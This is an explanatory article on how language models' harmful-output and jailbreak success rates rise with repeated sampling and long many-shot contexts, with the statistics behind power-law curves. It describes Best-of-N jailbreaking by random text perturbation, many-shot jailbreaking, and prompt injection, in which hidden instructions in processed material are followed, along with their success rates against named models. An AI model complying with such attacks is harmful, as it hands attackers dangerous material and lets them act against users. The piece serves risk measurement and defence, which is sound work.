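# How harmful output from language models grows with repeated sampling and longer context, and what that growth shows

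## Sampling, attempts and examples in the context

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by continuing a prompt. Developers train them to decline requests for harmful material, and they usually do, but the training only makes compliance less likely. A model that refuses a request once may comply if someone sends the same request thousands of times, or if the prompt is filled with examples of an assistant complying. Researchers find that harmful output rises along fairly regular curves as the number of attempts or examples grows. Interpreting these curves requires some knowledge of how a model draws an answer and what changes when the prompt gets longer.

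### From scores to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. It takes the context, which is the prompt plus the answer so far, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program picks one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the procedure until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

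Temperature is a number that divides the model's token scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 70%, 26% and 4%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens these to 88%, 12% and 0.2%, and raising it to 2 flattens them to 55%, 33% and 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always picking the top token, called greedy decoding, gives the same answer to the same prompt every time.

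The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses this to measure the effect of post-training. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues text of any kind. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, partly by imitating good answers and partly by reinforcement learning from human ratings.

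Yang and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and estimated how many tokens each model was effectively choosing among at each step. Post-training reduced that number by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as ten at the start of an answer, for instance from 12 to 1.2. They suspect that post-training mainly steers a model toward low-variety continuations that the base model could already produce, because a base model's choices also narrow when its answer begins with a few words in the post-trained style. Their tasks were ordinary ones, such as exam questions and story writing, so the figures measure how varied the models' choices were, not how probable harmful answers remained. Even with an effective count of 1.2, a model could still produce a particular alternative once in a thousand draws.

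### What a positive probability is worth

The softmax gives every token a probability greater than zero, because e raised to any finite power is positive. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is also positive. This means every finite string of tokens, including any harmful text, has some chance of appearing in reply to any prompt, ignoring rounding in the hardware.

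Training also pushes a model to put a little probability on every word. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that the penalty for a word that occurs in the training text grows without limit as the model's probability for that word approaches zero. They idealise a model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of language, which has most of the weight, and a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary.

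All this is very weak evidence about risk. If each token in a 100-token answer has probability 0.01 given the ones before it, the whole answer has probability 0.01^100, or 10^-200. Ten billion attempts a day would produce it about once in 10^190 days. If the uniform smear holds a fifth of the weight, spread over 50,000 words, it gives each word a probability of 0.000004, and a particular 100-word answer drawn only from the smear has a probability of about 10^-540. Such random draws also seldom make sense. When Hewitt and colleagues mixed a uniform smear into a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, its text became nonsense as soon as one stray word came up.

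However, any particular long answer is improbable, including an ordinary one. With 1.2 effective choices at each of 100 steps, there are about 80 million roughly equally likely answers. Each has a chance of about one in 80 million, but one of them always appears. The chance of harmful output is the total probability of all the answers that count as harmful. That total can be sizeable even when each answer's probability is tiny, and the softmax puts no useful lower limit on it.

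Many systems also truncate the distribution before drawing a token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 0.95. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) calls the excluded tokens unreachable. A model cannot produce an exact answer if any token in it is excluded at the step where it is needed.

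Top-p sampling can remove plausible words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p sampling at 0.95 discards every other continuation. Similarly, if the opening words of a refusal have 97% of the probability, top-p at 0.95 may remove every compliant opening, although the model could still comply later in its response. A measured rate of harmful output therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

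Outsiders cannot vary those settings on several current commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests. Amazon Web Services' page for the preceding version, *Claude Fable 5.1*, allows only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99, either of which can be left unset. Experiments that compare different temperatures therefore mostly need models whose weights are public.

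### The per-attempt rate and N attempts

The per-attempt rate, p, is the probability that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query-risk. Computing p exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all the answers that a judge, which is a classifier or another language model, labels harmful. Nobody can list all the answers, so researchers sample many and take the fraction labelled harmful. The judge's mistakes also affect p. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand gives an apparent rate of 0.001 even when no answer is harmful.

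Suppose someone sends the same prompt N times, each time in a fresh conversation. One attempt fails to produce a harmful answer with probability 1 − p. The attempts are independent, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one harmful answer is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 0.001 this comes to 63% after 1,000 attempts and above 99.99% after 10,000.

| Attempts (N) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
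|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.999% | 99.995% | 63% |

While N times p is well below 1, the chance of at least one harmful answer is close to N times p and grows in proportion to the number of attempts. When N times p reaches 1, the expected number of harmful answers is one, but the chance of seeing any is about 63%, because some runs of attempts yield two or three and others none. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat a million daily queries at a rate of one in a million as if the chance of a harmful answer were about 1, when 1 is the expected count.

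The formula also shows that a short test cannot rule out a small p. If 10,000 samples contain no harmful answer, p could still be as high as 0.0003, since a rate of that size would produce no harmful answers about one time in twenty. A single greedy answer is an even worse estimate of p, because it follows only the most likely token at each step. Angell and colleagues found that one Llama model gave harmful greedy answers to 1.6% of 313 requests, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests within 10,000 samples. The 74% is an attack success rate at N, the share of harmful requests that get at least one harmful answer within N attempts. It is an average over requests whose per-attempt rates may differ enormously.

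Rates can also differ between attempts, since some experiments word the request differently each time and each wording has its own rate. Jones and colleagues give the general formula for the chance of at least one harmful answer, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where each p is the rate for one wording. A thousand wordings with a rate of 0.001 each give a 63% chance, and so do 999 wordings with a rate of zero and one with a rate of 0.63. A tester who records only whether anything harmful appeared therefore cannot distinguish a model that is slightly unreliable on every wording from one that fails often on a single wording.

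### Examples in the context

A model's next-token probabilities depend on everything in the context, so examples placed there change its behaviour without changing its parameters. This is called in-context learning. For example, if the context contains a few English words paired with their French translations and then one more English word, a model will usually supply the French. Many-shot prompting extends this by filling the context with up to hundreds of example exchanges that show the desired behaviour.

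The method needs a long context. According to *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), the longest contexts grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens by default.

Anil and colleagues mostly measure the effect of added examples with the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a particular answer. A lower value means the answer is more likely. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 to 4.6. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the value for a whole answer is the sum of the values for its tokens. The answer with probability 10^-200 has a more manageable value of about 460.

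Negative log-likelihood can show changes that sampling would miss. If added examples raise an answer's probability from 10^-12 to 10^-8, a thousand samples taken before or after the change will almost certainly not contain that answer, but its negative log-likelihood drops from 27.6 to 18.4. However, the measure covers only the answers chosen for scoring. A model may also be giving more probability to other harmful answers, so one cannot directly convert the figure into a per-attempt rate.

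### Power laws

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^(-b). Taking logarithms gives log y = log a − b·log x, so its graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent b sets how steeply the line falls, and the intercept is its height at x = 1, where y equals a.

With a = 10 and b = 0.5, y is 10 at x = 1, 5 at x = 4, 2.5 at x = 16 and 1.25 at x = 64, so each fourfold increase in x halves y. If y is the negative log-likelihood of an answer and x is the number of examples, the probability of that answer rises from about 0.00005 with one example to 0.29 with 64, so a line with a gentle slope on logarithmic axes can represent a large change in behaviour.

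Anil and colleagues fit a slightly more general curve, C·n^(-α) + K, to the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers after n examples. The exponent α measures how fast the examples take effect, and C sets the starting height. The curve never drops below K, so when K is above zero, the line flattens out. They describe the intercept as the likelihood of success with no examples, which is a loose reading because the formula has no finite value at n = 0 and the line starts at one example.

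Power laws also appear in repeated sampling, where they are more surprising. If each attempt at a single request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. This falls exponentially, so each further batch of attempts of a given size multiplies it by the same factor, and its curve on log-log axes gets steeper as N grows. But *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that across many requests, minus the logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts.

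Two different procedures thus produce similar curves. Repeated sampling draws more times from a fixed distribution, either of answers to one prompt or of answers to prompts generated by one fixed recipe. Adding an example to the context changes the distribution itself. Either kind of growth might reflect a uniform noise floor, meaning that every request has about the same small chance of producing harmful output per attempt, whatever its wording. It might instead reflect reachable modes, which are particular sets of prompts or contexts that make harmful output likely but seldom occur in ordinary use.

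## How harmful output rises with repeated sampling

Some experiments on repeated sampling change the wording of the request slightly at each attempt, while others send the same prompt every time. The best-known success rates come from experiments that vary the wording, and they are higher than repeating the same prompt would achieve.

### Varying the wording

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, took 159 direct requests for harmful material from HarmBench, a public test set, and sent each one to a range of models up to 10,000 times. For each attempt, they made new random changes to the surface of the text, small enough that a person could still read it. A run ended at the first answer that the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, labelled harmful. They then read the flagged answers themselves and rejected false alarms. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave any relevant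 information, even if incomplete.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when asked each once in plain wording, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. After 10,000 varied attempts per request, the share that drew a harmful answer was 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Model (2024) | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
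| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

The figures for 10,000 attempts are close to a direct count of successful requests. The earlier columns are estimates. Each run stopped at its first success, so the researchers shuffled the order of the recorded attempts 100 times and averaged the results. Shuffling tends to move the one success earlier, so the values for small numbers of attempts are probably somewhat high.

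Requests presented as images or speech gave similar curves. With up to 7,200 attempts, 25% to 88% of the requests in the set succeeded as images, depending on the model, and 59% to 87% succeeded as speech.

### The fitted curve and its forecasts

Hughes and colleagues plotted minus the logarithm of the success rate against the number of attempts, with both axes logarithmic, and got nearly straight lines, which indicates a power law:

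−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

where ASR is the attack success rate at N and the logarithm is natural. Suppose a share u of the requests has not yet produced a harmful answer, so that ASR = 1 − u. Then −log(1 − u) equals u + u²/2 + u³/3 and so on, which is close to u when u is small. For GPT-4o after 10,000 attempts, u is 0.11 and −log(ASR) is 0.12. Toward the right of the graph, then, the line shows the share of requests still refused falling as a power of the number of attempts. The approximation breaks down on the left, where most requests are still refused. A success rate of 50% gives 0.69, and one of 0.6% gives 5.1.

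For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the negative log of the attack success rate, −log(ASR), is 0.89 at 100 attempts, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves it, which corresponds to an exponent b of about 0.28. The decline is slow because ASR is an average over requests whose success rates differ widely.

According to Hughes and colleagues, the exponent is similar for many models while the intercept varies a lot. The similarity is loose, since their success rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply exponents from about 0.25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini. Some models also depart from a power law. At large N, the success rate rises slightly faster than a power law for GPT-4o, while for Claude 3 Opus it levels off. The researchers attribute the levelling off to their procedure. A run stopped once an answer was flagged, so if they then rejected that answer,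 the request counted as a failure without getting its remaining attempts.

They also tested whether short runs could predict the results of long ones, which are expensive. They fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000. For text, the predicted success rates missed the observed ones by 4.4 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to be useful for a tenfold extrapolation, but the forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

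One cause was that the method assigned a success rate of zero to any request that had not succeeded in the first 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues then gave these requests small positive rates, drawn from a range that extended down to about one-thirtieth of the lowest rate among the requests that had succeeded. This cut the error from 3.3 points to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 5.0 to 3.3 for GPT-4o. But it made the forecasts for both Gemini models too high, and with image inputs the forecasts were too high by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The forecast thus depends on the rate assumed for requests that have not yet succeeded, and no single assumption suited every model.

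The predicted success rate approaches 100% as N grows, for any value of a and any positive b. Because this limit is built into the formula, a good fit up to 10,000 attempts cannot show that every request would eventually succeed.

### Repeating an unchanged prompt

For comparison, Hughes and colleagues sent each plain request 500 times at temperature 1, and success rose much more slowly than with varied wording. At 500 attempts, varied wording had a 23% success rate against Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 3.5 times that of plain repetition. Among the three models they highlight, the advantage reached a factor of 22. At temperature 0, repeating the plain request achieved almost nothing, but varied wording still worked. Its success rate after 10,000 attempts was between 0.7 points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro) lower than at temperature 1.

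They attribute the advantage to the extra variety in the inputs, but variety alone is not enough. If each attempt draws a new wording at random from the same recipe, the chance of at least one success on a given request is still 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the average success rate over all the wordings the recipe can produce. Varied wording therefore does better on a request only if this average is higher than the success rate for the plain wording.

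Repeating a request unchanged can still be an effective way to elicit harmful output when the model is weaker or more samples are drawn. Angell and colleagues ran their 10,000-sample test, mentioned earlier for one Llama model, on five small models with public weights. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, another public test set, and sampled answers at temperature 1 without rewording the requests. An automated judge scored about three million answers per model.

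| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The first column uses greedy decoding, so the two columns differ in sampling method as well as number of attempts. Still, models that look almost equally safe on one answer can differ widely after 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B differ by 1.3 points in the first column and by 56 in the second. The models' order can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small numbers of samples, but to more beyond about 1,000.

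These levels are not comparable with those for the commercial models of 2024, because the requests, judges and models all differ. Errors by the automated judge also matter more here than in a short test. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would make 63% of the requests count as successes. Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% shows that the judge did not make errors at that rate on every model, but it may still have made some.

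### Estimating rates too small to count

Counting harmful answers gives an imprecise estimate of their rate when they are rare. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the estimate is 0.001, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw answers from a different model that produces harmful ones more often, then correct the estimate for the difference between the two models.

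Call the model under test the target and the substitute the proposal. Both assign a probability to any answer x, written P_target(x) and P_proposal(x). Let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. After drawing k answers x₁, …, x_k from the proposal, the estimate of the target's per-attempt rate is

(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P_target(xᵢ) / P_proposal(xᵢ)

The ratio at the end is the weight of an answer. An answer that the proposal gives 5,000 times as often as the target counts for 1/5,000. The correction is exact on average because the proposal produces x with probability P_proposal(x), which cancels the denominator. This leaves the sum of P_target(x) over all harmful answers, which is by definition the per-attempt rate.

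Suppose the target's true rate of harmful answers is 0.0001. A sample of 500 answers from the target would contain nothing harmful about 95% of the time. Now suppose the proposal gives harmful answers half the time, and each of them is 5,000 times as likely as under the target. About 250 of its 500 answers are harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. These weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 0.0001.

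Real weights are much less even than this, which causes most of the difficulty. An ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target does, and every weight would equal the true rate. Nobody can sample from such a model directly. A bad proposal produces many harmful answers that the target would hardly ever give, and misses the kind that the target does give. Most weights are then close to zero and a very few are enormous, so a typical run underestimates the rate.

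Angell and colleagues make the proposal by shifting the target's internal activations, which keeps the two models close. They can mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or let the altered model write only the first few tokens. Once the original takes over, each token multiplies both probabilities in the ratio by the same factor, so only the opening tokens affect the weight. The researchers choose the strength of the shift, the mixture and the switching point on a tenth of the requests and use the same settings for the rest.

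With 1,000 importance samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. But the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found nothing harmful. The method also estimated probabilities far too small to check with 10,000 samples, including 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. The accuracy of those estimates depends on using a good proposal distribution for the request. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial systems. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

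### Success by number of attempts on 2026 models

Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, include some attack success rates by number of attempts. Most are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model processes for someone else, such as an email it is summarising. An attempt succeeds if the model follows the hidden instruction. Following a hidden instruction is a different failure from answering a harmful request, so these rates do not directly update the 78% and 89% figures from 2024.

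Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The security firm Gray Swan, which provided the benchmark, picked the attacks from public competitions because they worked on several models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
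| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among other developers' models, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests to agents less often than the other models compared.

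These levels are well below those of a year earlier. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported attack success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The change of benchmark may explain part of the gap. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, on a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The September figure for the same model is 4.8%, on the larger set.

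Attack success rates still rise with repeated attempts. Fable 5.1's rate rises about tenfold between 1 and 15 attempts, which is nearly proportional, as expected while success is rare. Opus 4.5's rate rises from 4.7% at 1 attempt to 63% at 100. If every attack had a 4.7% chance of working in every scenario, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The lower reported figure means that some combinations of attack and scenario worked much more often than others.

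Successes were more concentrated in Anthropic's July tests with an adaptive attacker, a program that refines its attacks against the test scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. With extended thinking on, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800, all in one scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.54% chance of success, about nine of the 14 scenarios would be expected to have at least one success. However, an attacker that learns can repeat what has just worked, so some of this concentration may come from the attacker rather than the model.

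For direct harmful requests, the cards often give an average over attempts, which hides the growth. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each on Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. The other 9.7% could come from six requests that always succeed, and more attempts would then add nothing. But if each of the 61 requests succeeds about one time in ten, ten attempts would get a harmful answer to 64% of them.

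Other developers publish few comparable figures. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results at several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score and Google's and Meta's documents did not show how results changed with repeated attempts.

### Whether safeguards change the slope

A safeguard can shift the whole line on the log-log graph or change its steepness. Doubling a in the formula shifts the line, and with an exponent of 0.28, an attacker then needs about 12 times as many attempts to reach any given success rate. Halving the exponent makes the line less steep and squares the number of attempts, so a success rate that took 100 attempts would take 10,000, and one that took 10,000 would take 100 million.

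There is little evidence on which of these happens. In a LessWrong thread on the paper, also titled *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a commenter had heard that defences against many-shot prompting only shift the curve, and asked whether the same was true for repeated sampling. Hughes replied that circuit breaking changes the exponent "a bit". Circuit breaking is a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful text. After 10,000 varied attempts, the attack success rate was 52% against a Llama model with this training and 94% against an ordinary one.

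A small difference in slope is hard to trust here because Llama 3's curve also flattened when the researchers rejected flagged answers. A separate result somewhat supports the idea that circuit breaking does more than make every request harder by the same factor. For most pairs of models, requests that took many attempts on one also took many on the other, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. The correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for the circuit-breaking model, so circuit breaking changed which requests were hard.

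Training a model to reason before it answers seems to have helped moderately. Hughes reported a 69.2% success rate for OpenAI's o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini, and described o1-mini's curve as similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In the 2025 NeurIPS version of the paper, Hughes and colleagues report that the method also works on o1.

The slope also depends on the attack. The standard procedure had a success rate of only 5% against Cygnet, a commercial system from Gray Swan with circuit breaking and other, undisclosed defences. When the researchers changed the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's request), the rate rose to 67% and the curve became much steeper. An exponent measured with one procedure therefore may not hold for the same safeguard under another.

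Hughes expected classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly. The 2026 system cards give figures with and without related safeguards against prompt injection, though not full curves. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer had a success rate by the 200th attempt of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In Anthropic's July coding tests, probes that look for injected instructions cut the success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% of attempts to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with any successful attack from 13 to 4 out of 40. For Mythos 5, the probes lowered the rate only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11.

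A combination of probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions did much better in tests with a web browser. Attackers with ten attempts per scenario succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 81 of 129 scenarios without these safeguards and in one with them. Against Opus 5, they succeeded in 11 without the safeguards and in none with them. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is still consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.2% per attempt, and it doesn't show how success would grow over thousands more. Anthropic also says that real attackers seldom get so many tries, because repeated attempts make detection more likely. Such detection limits the number of attempts without changing how success rises with each additional one.

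## Why the average follows a power law when single requests do not

If each attempt at a single request has a 0.01 chance of succeeding, doubling the attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies the chance that they all fail by about 0.00004. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, that chance falls much more slowly, and the same doubling multiplies it by 0.81. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer and colleagues ask how an average over many requests can follow a power law when the individual requests do not.

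They first checked that single requests follow the exponential formula. They plotted separate curves for each of the 159 HarmBench requests in Hughes and colleagues' records, and for each of 128 mathematics problems answered by the Pythia family of small models. The individual curves were exponential even for models whose average followed a power law, so the power law must come from the averaging.

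### How exponentials average to a power law

Call the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer the remaining share. It equals 1 − ASR. If f(p) is the density of per-attempt rates across the requests, then

1 − ASR = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

with p running from 0 to 1. When N is large, nearly all the requests with rates well above 1/N have succeeded, so only the density near zero matters. Suppose it has the form C·p^(b−1) there. For such small rates, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), and substituting u = Np gives

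1 − ASR ≈ C·N^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

with u running from 0 to infinity. The integral over u no longer contains N. Its value is Γ(b), the gamma function, which is a fixed number for any given b. The remaining share therefore falls as a power law with exponent b. So does −log(ASR), which is nearly equal to it at large N.

A rough argument gives the same result without the integral. A request whose rate is ten times 1/N has almost no chance of going N attempts without a harmful output, while one whose rate is a tenth of 1/N has a 90% chance. The requests that remain after N attempts are therefore roughly those with rates below 1/N. With a density of C·p^(b−1), their share is proportional to N^(−b), so each tenfold increase in attempts removes the same proportion of the remaining requests.

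If the rates have density 0.3·p^(−0.7) on the interval from 0 to 1, then b is 0.3 and the share of requests with a rate below x is x^0.3. Half the requests have rates above about 0.1, but 25% have rates below 0.01 and 6% have rates below 0.0001. The table compares this set with one in which every request has a rate of 0.0148.

| Attempts | Remaining share, unequal rates | Remaining share, all rates 0.0148 |
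|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 44% | 86% |
| 100 | 22% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 0.00003% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | effectively none |

The set with equal rates looks much safer for the first few dozen attempts. The two sets match at 100 attempts, and by 1,000 almost every request in the equal-rate set has produced harmful output at least once. The unequal set loses about half of its remaining requests with each tenfold increase in attempts, much as the requests sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

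The same comparison counts against the simplest form of the uniform noise floor, in which every request has the same chance of a harmful answer on each attempt. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 50% of requests within 10,000 varied attempts. A single shared rate would have to be about 0.00007 to produce that result, and the success rate would then have been 0.7% after 100 attempts and 7% after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues estimated 11% and 30%. All requests could still share a small minimum rate, with some requests above it, but that minimum could not be much above 0.00007, since half the requests produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

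### The two theorems and the Llama exception

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the connection in both directions. Their sufficiency theorem, a rigorous version of the derivation above, is that if the density near zero is C·p^(b−1) plus terms that shrink faster, then −log(ASR) approaches C·Γ(b)·N^(−b) as N grows. Their necessity theorem is the converse, that if −log(ASR) approaches A·N^(−b), then under mild regularity conditions the density near zero must approach (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1).

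Both theorems concern unlimited attempts and a continuous density, while the experiments stop at 10,000 attempts and use at most a few hundred requests. A line that is straight from 100 to 10,000 attempts shows that the density is close to a power of p for rates between roughly 0.01 and 0.0001, but it gives little evidence about much lower rates.

Whether the average follows a power law, and with what exponent, depends on how the rates are distributed. If they are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the exponent is 1. The Beta and Kumaraswamy distributions, two flexible families on the interval from 0 to 1, can give any positive exponent. But a distribution that starts at a minimum rate m above zero does not give a power law. For example, if its density is proportional to 1/p from m upward, −log(ASR) falls as (1 − m)^N/N, and the exponential factor eventually dominates. The researchers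 added a parameter for the maximum of the Kumaraswamy distribution because in most cases even the highest measured rates were only around 0.01 or 0.1. With that parameter, the distribution fitted the measured rates well.

This also explains why Llama 3 8B was the one model in their comparison that departed from the law, with −log(ASR) falling faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, every request to that model succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so the set had no tail of very hard requests to slow the decline. The 94% success rate mentioned earlier for an ordinary Llama model is lower, probably because it excludes flagged answers that Hughes and colleagues rejected after reading them.

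It is less clear why the rates pile up near zero in this way. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and report a striking pattern such as a power law. Neither explanation has to do with how language models work. If they are right, a set of requests chosen differently might not produce a power law.

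### Forecasts from a hundred attempts

If the distribution of success rates determines the curve, a forecaster can fit the distribution instead of extending the curve. The rates of requests that have not yet succeeded are unknown, but the number of such requests constrains the low end of the distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues built an estimator on this idea and tested it on simulated data with a known exponent. Its relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the curve, which they equate to needing 100 to 10,000 times less sampling.

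Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply a similar idea to real attacks. They assume that the rates follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). The average then has an exact formula:

1 − ASR = Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+N) / (Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+N))

For large N this is close to Γ(α+β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α), so α takes the place of b. The worked density above is the Beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 1.

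They estimate α by finding the values of α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. Then they start from the success rate measured at n attempts and extend it to N:

1 − ASR(N) = (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

A larger α means that the remaining share falls faster. If 22.5% of requests remain after 100 attempts, getting down to 5% takes about 15,000 attempts at α = 0.3 but only 1,200 at α = 0.6. (A remark in the paper that a small α means rapid growth in risk contradicts its own formula.)

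Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three automated ways of varying the prompt, two target models and two judges, for 12 combinations in all. With 100 attempts per request, their forecast of the success rate at 1,000 attempts was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A naive forecast, which treats each request's observed success rate as exact even when it is zero, was off by 12.04 points. Their method still did fairly well when fitted to only 40 requests, with an error of 2.9 points.

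A forecast error that is small in percentage points can be large relative to the share of requests still without a success. For random changes to the text sent to GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, the forecast success rate was 89.4% and the true rate was 92.6%. The forecast therefore left 10.6% of requests without a success, 43% more than the true 7.4%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Forecasts would tend to be too low if the exponent rose with N, although a Beta distribution could also fit badly in other ways.

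This forecast also always approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an alternative in which a fraction π of requests has a rate of exactly zero, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. A hundred attempts are hardly enough to distinguish such requests from ones with very small positive rates.

### A change from a power law to an exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the shape of the curve can change when an attacker adds text designed to weaken refusals. They sampled repeatedly from Llama and OLMo models, with and without such text, and used the model Mistral-7B as the judge. Without the added text, the remaining share followed a power law. With it, the share acquired an exponential factor:

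- without added text, 1 − ASR ≈ C·N^(−ν)
- with added text, 1 − ASR ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

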